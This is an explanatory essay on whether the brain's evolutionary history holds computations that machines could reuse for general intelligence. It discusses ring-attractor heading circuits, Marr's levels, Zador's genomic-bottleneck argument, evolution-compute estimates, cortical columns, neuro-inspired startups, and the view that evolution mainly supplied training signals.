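# Does the brain's evolutionary history contain reusable computations for general intelligence?

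## What it would mean for evolution to leave reusable computations in the brain

A nervous system is a network of cells that carries signals between an animal's senses and muscles. In many species, it also stores the effects of experience. Natural selection has shaped nervous systems for roughly 600 million years. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have borrowed ideas from neuroscience since the 1940s, and people in both fields still disagree about how much is left to borrow.

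Some people think brains contain tested computations that engineers could copy into machines. Others think evolution's main contribution is the brain's inherited rewards and aversions, which shape what it pursues. Researchers who stress the body reply that evolved computations are too closely fitted to particular bodies, energy budgets and ways of life to transfer well to machines. Many in machine learning expect general learning methods, given enough data and computing power, to make it unnecessary to copy anything the brain inherited. These groups are often arguing about different things, because "the brain's computations" can mean anything from a wiring diagram to a sense of hunger.

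### A circuit that tracks direction

A fruit fly walking in the dark still keeps track of which way it is facing. Its brain has a ring-shaped structure containing "compass" neurons, each most active when the fly faces a particular direction. Only one patch of the ring is active at any moment. This "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stops.

The standard model of such a circuit is the ring attractor. Neurons with similar preferred directions excite each other and all of them inhibit each other broadly, so that one bump survives and the rest of the ring falls silent. Two further sets of neurons receive the fly's turning speed and push the bump sideways. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the model as one equation per neuron:

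$$\tau \dot h_j = -h_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \left[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k) + v\,\sin(\theta_j-\theta_k)\right]\phi(h_k) + c$$

Here $h_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$, $\theta_j$ is its preferred direction, and $N$ is the number of neurons. The cosine term, with strength $J_E$, provides the excitation between neighbours, and $J_I$, which is negative, provides the broad inhibition. The sine term shifts the bump in proportion to the turning speed $v$. The function $\phi$ is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, $c$ is a constant background input, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the network responds.

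A *computational primitive* is a basic operation, circuit pattern or learning rule from which more complex abilities are built. The ring attractor, a circuit that can maintain a stable sense of heading, is a fair candidate. An animal with a stable sense of heading can keep a running total of its outward journey and then walk straight home. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* lists this ability among the behaviours that depend on a heading estimate.

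A primitive is *transferable* if we can describe it without reference to the tissue, if it works in another medium, and if it helps on tasks outside the animal's original way of life. The heading circuit meets the first two conditions, since the equation above describes it without any biology and runs on a laptop. The third condition is harder to meet. Noorman and colleagues note that theorists use networks of the same family to explain working memory and the control of movement, which is a reason to hope for wider use but doesn't demonstrate it.

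*General intelligence* means the ability to learn and solve a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones, and it comes in degrees. A compass has little of it, but it is an open question whether parts like this one would help people build a system that has a lot.

### Problem, algorithm and implementation

The usual framework for this question comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that one can analyse any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restates them. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that reach or approximate a solution. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

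The fly's problem is to keep an estimate of an angle up to date from a stream of turning speeds. The algorithm is a bump that slides round a ring, and the implementation is a set of neurons in the fly's head. A programmer would probably store a single number and add the turn to it at each time step, which is a different algorithm. So a machine can solve the fly's problem without inheriting anything from the fly.

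An algorithm can be transferred only if it can be separated from its implementation. If the bump depended on some chemical peculiarity of fly neurons, copying the method would mean copying the neurons. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, called their levels nearly independent, but they also wrote that the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as on the problem. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, argued that stressing the levels' independence had been useful thirty years earlier, but that it was time to stress their connections again.

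The heading circuit shows how one level can affect another. Theorists had assumed that an accurate ring needs many neurons, because in a small ring the bump should slide towards a few directions and stick there. The fly's ring has few neurons, yet its bump did not do this in imaging experiments. Noorman and colleagues proved that a ring of $N$ neurons has exactly $N-3$ strengths of excitation at which the sticking disappears, so a ring of six has three. At these strengths, the ring is more sensitive to noise and to small errors in tuning. If the fly does use this solution, selection tuned part of the circuit to cope with a shortage of neurons that a computer does not face.

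The term "implementation" may also be too broad. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) splits it into the system's internal causal structure, the functions it serves for the organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment. An engineer who reproduces the causal structure of a fly's compass in silicon still leaves out what the compass does for the fly and how the fly interacts with its environment. Objections to transfer that are based on the body are mostly about these two omissions.

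### The vocabulary of machine learning

An *artificial neural network* is a program built from simple units loosely based on neurons. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes the version that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised in the 1940s. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by a number called a *weight*, adds up the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it.

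*Training* means adjusting the weights, usually from a random start, until the network does better by some measure. The *training signal* is the reward, error or other feedback that a learning system uses to improve. In supervised learning, it comes from labelled examples, such as pictures of giraffes with the label "giraffe". In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, sometimes receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded.

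Data alone never determine what a learner should conclude. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives the example of predicting the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner that considers only straight lines answers 10. One that can use fourth-degree polynomials has five adjustable numbers to fit four data points, so it can match the data perfectly and answer 42. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others before it has seen the data. Every learner has one, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that for any learner there is some distribution of data on which it does badly. "General" intelligence therefore cannot mean success on every conceivable problem. The question is whether the biases evolution left in brains suit a broad range of problems or only the ones that flies and apes faced.

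A *transformer* is a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each item in a sequence, such as a word in a sentence, it computes how strongly to draw on other items and mixes their information accordingly. A *large language model* is a very large network, now nearly always a transformer, whose basic training is to predict the next word or word-fragment in enormous amounts of text. A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Modellers can now base simulations on connectomes. In *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*, for example, Chang, Huang and Lo (2023) compared simulated heading circuits based on the fly's connectome.

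### Five things evolution could have supplied

If evolution did leave something in animals' brains that would help a machine, it could be specific wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which and how strongly. In the fly, that would be the ring and the neurons that shift its activity, and an engineer would copy the wiring diagram.

The reusable computation could instead be a learning rule, a procedure for changing connections in response to experience. The best-known learning rule for artificial neural networks is back-propagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the network's error. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats how brains could implement anything similar as an open question.

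An overall architecture is coarser than wiring. It specifies the main parts and which parts feed into which, and leaves the details to learning. One candidate in the mammalian cerebral cortex is the canonical microcircuit, a layered pattern of excitatory and inhibitory connections. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* (Bosman and Aboitiz, 2015) discusses it as a basic motif behind many sensory and cognitive processes.

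Evolution might also leave the brain with training signals, so that it inherits little knowledge of the world but very good feedback about what counts as doing well. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesise that the brain optimises many measures of success, which differ between regions and change as the animal grows up. In artificial systems, the choice of training signal can strongly affect performance. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4's training on text prediction, since 30 appears more often in writing.

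Finally, evolution could have supplied a developmental programme, a set of genetic instructions that grows all the rest. A genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain (a mismatch Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*), so it has to hold rules for wiring. What those rules produce without help from experience is *innate structure*. Rats, for example, have an innate capacity to form maps of their surroundings, which they use to learn each particular map. Their hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and a map of this kind appears the first time a pup explores open ground outside the nest.

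Settling the question for one of these leaves it open for the others. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* treats a network's goal, learning rule and circuit architecture as separate design choices, so an engineer can keep one while replacing the rest. They also can't be reliably inferred from each other. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* points out that if a set of connection strengths is the best for one goal, it is also the best for infinitely many others, so even a perfect connectome would not reveal what the brain was trained to do. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and goals predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well, so predicting those responses does not settle which architecture or goal the brain has. If copied fly wiring fails on a new task, that is little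 evidence about whether animal-like rewards would help, and the success of a brain-inspired learning rule would not show that the wiring is useful.

Poggio wanted to add learning and evolution to Marr's list as separate levels, arguing that someone who knew how to evolve a learner would not need to understand what it learned. His colleague Joel Leibo objected that evolution might just be another learning algorithm, which would put it at the algorithmic level. The objection seems right as a point about levels. It also suggests a sixth option, copying the process of evolution and ignoring its products, but that differs from reusing what brains already contain.

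### From the first nervous systems to humans

The figure of 600 million years refers roughly to when the first nervous systems and the first bilaterians appeared. Bilaterians are animals with a left and a right side, including flies, octopuses and people. Max Bennett, an independent researcher who writes on brain evolution, uses the figure this way in *The Evolution of Human Intelligence*, which starts about 600 million years ago with brainless early animals and then the first bilaterians. The first vertebrate brain appeared about 100 million years later.

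Nobody has found a fossil of the first nervous system. The oldest definite animal fossils are about 574 million years old and come from frond-like creatures that, on current interpretations, had neither muscles nor nerves. Biologists therefore rely on molecular clocks, which use genetic differences between living species to estimate when their lineages split. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) puts the origin of animals just after 600 million years ago, but *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) puts it 100 to 200 million years earlier.

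| Event | Millions of years ago |
|---|---|
| First animals | 599–590 (Carlisle and colleagues) or about 800–700 (Lole Durbin and colleagues) |
| Ancestor of jellyfish, flies and people, which probably had nerves | 587–580 or about 745–709 (same two studies) |
| First bilaterians | 578–568 or about 692–667 (same two studies) |
| First vertebrates | about 500 |
| Split between the lineages of birds and mammals | about 340 |
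| First placental mammals, with the basic layout of the neocortex in place | about 100 |
| *Homo sapiens* | a few hundred thousand years ago |

The dispute over the early rows is about what an absence of fossils proves. A molecular clock needs an upper limit, a date at which animals did not yet exist, and this usually comes from a deposit that should have preserved animals but contains none. Carlisle and colleagues used two Chinese deposits, dated to about 602 and 587 million years ago. Lole Durbin and colleagues compared the younger one, the Weng'an, with a Mongolian deposit that has similar preservation and microfossils. The Mongolian rocks also contain no definite animals, yet they formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. This is a strong reason to distrust the Weng'an limit, but weaker support for any particular older date. *Early animal evolution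 and the origins of nervous systems* defends the younger view because searches for convincing older fossils keep failing. If the younger clock is right, "600 million years" overstates the age of bilaterians by about 20 to 30 million years; if the older one is right, it understates their age by 70 to 90 million.

Nervous systems may have evolved more than once. Some genome studies suggest that comb jellies, which have nerves, split from other animals before sponges, which have none. If so, either nervous systems evolved twice or sponges lost theirs. Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015), in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems*, warn that the methods used to build the evolutionary tree may have misplaced comb jellies, and lean towards a single origin. Biologists call similarity inherited from a common ancestor *homology*, and similarity that evolved separately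 *convergent evolution*.

Comparing living species can show which structures appeared when and which behaviours came with them, but the algorithms linking the two, the middle of Marr's three levels, have to be inferred. *Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) proposes, as a first approximation, that early bilaterians steered towards good things and away from bad ones, early vertebrates added reinforcement learning, and early mammals added the ability to simulate actions before taking them.

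### What selection rewards

Natural selection makes heritable variants more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring than the rivals around at the time. It favors a brain circuit only for its effect on reproduction. A fly's compass therefore has to be good enough for the fly to out-breed slightly different flies, but it doesn't have to be the best compass possible.

Evolution also works step by step from existing parts. Bennett compares this to television sets, which had to run on the low voltage that homes already had because electric lighting came first. Unlike a human designer, evolution cannot prepare for a use that does not exist yet. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* adds that evolved nervous systems follow no overall principle of simplicity, which makes it hard to tell from the outside which parts of a circuit are needed for its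 function and which are left over from its history.

We can't assume that evolved computations are general, any more than we can assume they are optimal. An animal lives in a *niche*, the particular environment and way of life to which its species is adapted, and selection does not act directly on its ability to solve problems that never arise there. Selection can even work against open-ended learning. Zador imagines a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a competitor that starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both end up equally good, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter.

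Adult performance need not be equal, though. When conditions change within a single lifetime, fixed behaviour may limit how well an adult can do, and a mixture of instinct and learning can do better despite the slow start. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are. Selection can favour learning in such a case, but the learning ability it favours won't necessarily work well for anything other than locating fruit.

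## The case that selection refined computations machines can reuse

People who hold the primitives view think that selection for ordinary abilities, such as finding food and escaping predators, left animals with circuits and wiring rules that are also useful for many other tasks. Their view doesn't require selection for general intelligence as such, which has never occurred.

Zador made the fullest case for this in 2019. Three years later he and 26 co-authors, among them the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called for a large research programme based on it: Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, want engineers to find the principles of biological intelligence and use them in computers and robots. Neither paper sets the argument out in numbered steps, but together they come to something like this:

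1. Animals owe much of what they can do to innate structure, and they learn quickly because of it.
2. Selection shaped that structure over hundreds of millions of years, testing it on an enormous number of individuals.
3. A genome is too small to list a large brain's connections, so it must hold compact rules for wiring.
4. Compact rules tend to be generic, and generic rules tend to work on tasks beyond the ones that selected them.
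5. Human reasoning is a recent addition to this older machinery and needed few new principles.
6. So engineers will reach general intelligence sooner if they find these rules and use them than if they train every system from scratch.

The evidence for innate structure is good. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and colts walk within hours. Zador mentions an artificial network that needed more than ten million labelled examples to learn to answer questions about pictures. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to get that many answers. Children may learn mostly from unlabelled experience, which is plentiful, as many AI researchers argue, but a colt has had very little experience of any kind when it stands up.

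The premise fits colts and spiders much better than it fits humans. Zador himself calls us an outlier, because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. He thinks our learning still builds on innate circuits. For example, infants can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

### Reasoning as a recent addition

The idea that reasoning depends on older abilities comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a 1988 passage that both papers draw on, he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because unconscious knowledge of how to perceive and move supports it. He argued that abstract thought seems hard to us because our species took it up less than 100,000 years ago and hasn't mastered it yet.

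Zador also argues that a machine as intelligent as a mouse might be only a small step from one as intelligent as a person. Evolution took about 400 million years to get from the first vertebrates, which may have been roughly as clever as a shark, to placental mammals with their neocortex (the layered outer sheet of the brain), while modern humans appeared only very recently. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks.

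Time is a poor measure of difficulty, though. A change can happen quickly once and still have been very unlikely to happen at all.

Language models support Moravec's claim that perception and movement are harder to engineer than abstract thought, since machines learned to converse fluently before they could reliably load a dishwasher. But they count against the claim that reasoning needs a sensorimotor foundation, because they were built without one. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. By 2022 he and his co-authors accepted that language models could hold cogent conversations, but said that the models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they lacked real-world experience. That criticism fits the models of 2022 better than today's. A defender of Moravec can say that human writing already contains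 much of what people learned through their bodies. If so, the models acquired the foundation from text, without anyone copying a brain circuit.

Max Bennett's five breakthroughs suggest an order in which the older machinery appeared. Early bilaterians could steer, early vertebrates learned by trial and error, and early mammals could simulate events mentally. Early primates could also model their own minds and those of other animals, which helped them predict a rival's behaviour and learn skills by watching. Humans then added language, which lets people share what they have imagined. Each ability builds on earlier ones. For instance, trial-and-error learning needs some outcomes to count as good or bad already, and steering provides that distinction.

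This sequence of breakthroughs gives engineers an order in which to build, but they still have to infer the algorithm behind each one.

Zador and colleagues propose a similar progression of tests, which they call the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, which can be a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam. The tests would run from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. Zador and colleagues suggest that adapting a successful system from one species to another may be straightforward, because animals evolve new skills quickly when they move into new environments, which suggests that they share a solid core. This is decent evidence that selection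 can adapt the core to a new way of life. But selection does so over many generations while the body also changes, and an engineer would hope to adapt the core without needing many generations or a changing body.

### How much a genome can specify

Zador's most distinctive argument starts from the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. There are four possible letters, so each carries at most 2 bits of information:

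$$3.1\times10^{9}\times 2 \approx 6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}$$

That is a little under 800 megabytes. On the other side of the comparison is the brain's wiring. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the human brain has 86 billion neurons with more than 1,000 connections each on average, so $10^{14}$ synapses (the junctions between neurons) is a reasonable round number. To specify where one synapse leads, we have to pick one neuron out of 86 billion, which takes $\log_2(8.6\times10^{10})\approx 36$ bits. A full list would therefore need

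$$10^{14}\times 36 = 3.6\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

The list is about 580,000 times too big for the genome. Zador describes the gap as at least six orders of magnitude. That is slightly too high, since even his own rounder inputs give about 620,000, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The genome also has to build a liver and an immune system, which leaves even less space for wiring.

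Small animals don't face this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Specifying one of the 302 neurons takes just over 8 bits, so the whole wiring list fits into about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

Larger brains have to grow from rules, and a very short rule can determine a great many connections. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a brain of any size, although Zador admits the result would not be very interesting. His other example is "given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible".

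The Go example shows that the arithmetic alone settles little. That rule is short because it leaves nearly all the work to a search for good connections. A small genome is therefore just as compatible with a brain that inherits an excellent learning procedure and almost nothing else. Zador needs the evidence from colts and spiders to argue for innate circuits.

### Whether compact rules are reusable rules

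Zador thinks the genomic bottleneck makes the rules more general as well as shorter. In machine learning, limiting a model's flexibility often improves its performance on new examples, because the model can't memorise the accidents of its training data. This is why the learner that could only draw straight lines through 2, 4, 6, 8 got the sensible answer. Zador suggests that the genome's limited capacity affects brains in the same way. The genome can't record every detail of ancestral life, so the rules it passes on tend to be generic and to generalise well. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports a similar effect in artificial networks, where compression favoured simple circuit patterns that could be reused.

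He supports this with two observations. The wiring of the visual cortex is quite similar to that of the auditory cortex, as we would expect if one basic circuit served many purposes with small variations. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so mammals could perhaps have had larger genomes, and the tight limit may be an advantage. The cortical similarity is the better evidence, because any animal with a brain like ours would need compact rules even if its genome were as large as the lungfish's. That genome would still be about 14,000 times too small to list a human brain's connections.

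A compact rule is not necessarily reusable, however. The statistical argument is that a simple rule should do well on new examples *from the same source*. The straight line correctly predicts 10 if the series continues as it began, but there is no particular reason to expect it to predict a different series. In selection, the examples came from the niches where an animal's ancestors lived.

Zador's own example of burrowing deer mice shows the problem. Two closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by a mother of the other species still dig their biological parents' kind of burrow. The instructions for digging must be in the genome, so they went through the same bottleneck as everything else in it and are presumably compact. Yet they produce a specific behavior, digging one particular style of burrow. Gardner, in *Where are the cores in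 this thing?*, concludes more cautiously than Zador that networks closer to the brain's design might solve additional problems that have the same structure as those the brain evolved to solve.

Survival in varied conditions would be a better reason to expect a rule to be widely useful. The burrowing instructions differ between neighbouring species of mouse. But if some feature of cortical wiring stayed the same while mammals became bats, whales and people, it has been under selection across a much wider range of problems. The primitives view therefore needs comparative evidence about which computations animals have kept, and the genome arithmetic is no substitute for that evidence.

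Zador also argues that what people call general intelligence isn't general at all, because they want machines that match human abilities, which are specialised. An aeroplane flies faster and higher than any bird but can't swoop silently out of a tree to catch a mouse. If we want exactly what a bird does, we need something built like a bird, and he thinks the same holds for minds. This narrower goal makes transfer easier, since a computation would only have to help with the things people do. But the analogy is much too weak to support his conclusion that only a machine structured similarly to a brain can match us. Language models already do many specialised human tasks, though their design only loosely resembles the cortex.

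### The amount of search behind a brain

The other main reason to think that brains contain something valuable is the amount of selection that shaped them. Zador describes selection acting on "countless quadrillions of individuals", and he and his co-authors say that engineers can find general-purpose circuits faster by using the results of evolution's search.

As part of a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution's search took. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors were alive at any one time, and that the average ancestor's nervous system did about as much computation as a nematode worm's. Her median estimate was about $10^{41}$ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic), about 40 quadrillion times as many as Google used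 to train PaLM, its 2022 large language model.

Cotra gave this evolution estimate 10% of the weight in her forecast, so it had little effect on the forecast's central date in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment, concludes that this date no longer seems plausible, but that is not a reason to reject the evolution estimate.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had earlier made a similar calculation from neuron counts. They took $10^{19}$ insects, each with the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons alive at once. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second to run, and a realistic one takes over a million. They estimated that a computer would need to perform between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second to replay a billion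 years of this activity in one year, though multiplying out their inputs puts the lower end nearer $10^{34}$. With that correction, the year's total would be between about $3\times10^{41}$ and $3\times10^{51}$ operations, and Cotra's figure is just below this range. Shulman and Bostrom's calculation also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and environments, which could add a great deal.

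A large search doesn't guarantee a good result, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which evolution's search was inefficient. Much of the selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as the chemistry of cells and the contest between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. Greater intelligence often requires more energy and delays maturity, so selection can act against it even where it brings some benefit, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom think that an engineer who avoided this waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25.

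The inherited result of evolution's search has to fit into less than 800 megabytes of DNA, along with the instructions for the rest of the body, however many operations the search took. If that information is worth copying, it is because it is hard to find by other means.

It is difficult to judge from our own existence how hard these computations are to find. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect and raise it against the argument that AI must be feasible because blind evolution produced us. How much it weakens that argument depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. They conclude that the evolutionary record rules out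 many particular ways in which intelligence might have been extremely hard to evolve, but not the general possibility.

The case for the primitives view is stronger if intelligence is hard to find. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to find it, animal brains may contain something that engineers would be very unlikely to come across by searching, and copying it would be very useful. If intelligence is easy to find, engineers can probably find their own version and have less need of evolution's. So the claim that evolution shows intelligence to be easy weakens the claim that we must copy the brain to get it.

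In a set of slides, Shulman considers how octopuses, crows and elephants could all have become clever, given that their common ancestor was something like a flatworm. Human-level intelligence may evolve without much difficulty, or the hard step may come between a crow's or chimpanzee's level and ours. He also raises the possibility that the ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend, and that we find such an ancestor in our past because only planets that had one produced observers. All these animals would then share an old, rare and extensible design. This is only a possibility, but it is probably the version of history that would best support the primitives view.

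### The cortical column

If the mammalian cortex repeats one general-purpose circuit, the boldest candidate is the cortical column. In the 1950s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons stacked vertically through all the layers responded to similar stimuli, while neurons to the side could respond quite differently, with abrupt shifts about every half millimetre. Other physiologists found similar patterns in many sensory areas and some "higher" ones. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how Mountcastle came to regard the column as an "elementary unit of organization" for the whole cortex.

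If the same small unit handles touch, sight and planning, it may run one algorithm that works on almost anything, and an AI engineer would only have to understand it once. Jeff Hawkins, who co-wrote the NeuroAI paper, has built a theory of intelligence on this idea. He proposes that each column learns its own models of whole objects and the columns reach a shared conclusion by something like a vote.

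Fifty years after Mountcastle discovered cortical columns, the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They based their case partly on comparisons between species. In many animals, the visual cortex has alternating columns for input from the left and right eyes. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* notes that tree shrews lack these columns, and that in squirrel monkeys they vary between individuals and even within one animal's brain.

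Columns are also hard to find under a microscope. Stained slices of cortex show vertical bands of cells but no boundary where one column stops and the next begins. To solve this, Mountcastle proposed a much narrower unit, the minicolumn, which he thought was set apart by stronger connections vertically than horizontally. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* reports that better methods did not support this: in one reconstruction, 90% of the synapses connected with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre from the minicolumn. Dale Purves and colleagues went further than Horton and Adams and argued that columnar patterns are a by-product of the rules by which synapses form and play no role in how the brain works. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* describes their position alongside that of János Szentágothai, who thought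 that modules helped the brain operate.

Defenders point to how columns respond when an animal sees or feels something. *Columnar connectome* describes them as modules less than a millimetre wide, each containing tens of thousands of neurons. The neurons in a column respond best to similar stimuli, though they aren't identical, so a single stimulus can activate the whole group at once. Researchers have observed these joint responses with electrodes, optical imaging and high-resolution brain scans.

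That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the pattern exists, but Horton and Adams doubted that it has a function. Neurons can respond as a group without the grouping affecting what the cortex computes. The tree shrew is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that a mammal can see without separate columns for each eye, but those are only one kind of column, and a circuit could repeat across the cortex without boundaries between the copies. The objections therefore weaken the idea of the column as a self-contained module more than the looser idea of a canonical microcircuit, which Zador relies on. Neither idea is much use to an engineer until someone establishes what the circuit computes.

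### Two companies betting on it

Flourish, an American startup, hopes to get further. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist whose previous company developed the technology behind Meta's gesture-reading wristband, founded it in 2025 with the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. Wired reported on 4 June 2026 that Flourish had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, about a fifth of it from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, relays that report and names Alphabet's investment arm GV and the venture firm Lux Capital among the other backers. Five weeks before the Wired report, Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) described funding talks at the same valuation, citing unnamed people familiar with them.

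Flourish says it aims to build AI models that use much less power than large language models. It plans to study cortical columns, among other subjects, in an in-house neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. According to Deutscher, the company expects a breakthrough within five years and wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices before then.

Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that consumption by more than a factor of ten. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a factor of 30 would put the card at around 600 watts. Comparing wattage doesn't show how much useful work each does, and saving energy is a different goal from coping with unfamiliar problems. Flourish could achieve what it has promised without settling whether columns contain a general-purpose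 algorithm. Continuous learning is more relevant to general intelligence, since it would help on many kinds of task. Some investors think the idea is worth a large gamble, but their investment is not evidence that columns compute anything general.

Opteran, a British company, makes the more literal claim. Its *Intelligence isn't artificial. It's natural* says the company has created "a repeatable way to harness 600 million years of evolution". The method is to identify a valuable behaviour in an animal, isolate the algorithm that drives it, and run that algorithm as software on a machine. One of the company's examples is the circuitry that honeybees use to control their flight. Excell's *Reverse engineering the insect brain* reports that Opteran spun out of the University of Sheffield in 2020. Opteran's *Our journey to create Natural Intelligence* says that its research began in 2013 with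 $10 million in grants, and that it raised another $15 million in seed funding between 2020 and 2022.

A robot that steers with a bee's algorithm would be an example of an evolved computation working in another medium. But Opteran sells navigation and autonomy for mobile machines, and bees also have to navigate. If the product works as described, it shows that engineers can move a computation out of the animal while keeping it on much the same job. Research close to the company suggests that even this may be difficult. The University of Sheffield, announcing work on insect-inspired robots with a comment from Opteran's chief scientific officer, James Marshall, said that an insect's body and senses crucially shape its intelligence, and that its constant interaction with the world simplifies what its brain has to do. An engineer who copies only the brain's computation therefore has to find another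 way to do what the insect's body and senses contribute.

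## The case that evolution's main contribution is what the brain is trained to pursue

A colt that walks within hours of birth has clearly inherited something, but we can't tell from its first steps which part of its brain holds the inheritance. People who hold the training-signal view think it is mostly in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, small structures beneath the cortex that also control hunger, breathing and body temperature. They think most of the rest of the brain is a general learner that does little of use until it has had some experience, and that evolution mainly supplied the rewards, aversions and other signals that train it.

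The view's main advocates are Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. Marblestone argues in Asterisk that engineers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals. They tend to choose mathematically simple ones, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone proposed in 2016 that the brain has many measures of success, and later told Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that evolution may have arranged these measures into a curriculum.

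### A general learner and its fixed signals

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem* consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions), and takes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Byrnes (2022), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, claims that the learning subsystem's outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning. The genome still supplies the rules for changing connections, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Similarly, an artificial network with random weights has an architecture and an inductive bias but can't yet do anything useful.

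The steering subsystem changes much less with experience than the learning subsystem does. It produces reflexes and sends training signals to the learning subsystem. It also has its own sensory circuits, including the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that responds to movement, faces and threats without waiting for the cortex. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run.

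Survival and reproduction would be poor training signals because they come too late for the animal to learn from them. Marblestone thinks evolution supplied intermediate rewards instead. Food and warmth are obvious examples, but animals also find play and exploration rewarding long before the skills they practise become useful.

Byrnes complains that Zador's 2019 paper discusses innateness across the whole brain without considering that the cortex and brainstem might be very different. If Byrnes is right, the colt is evidence about brainstems, and its cortex may have started with no useful skills. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond.

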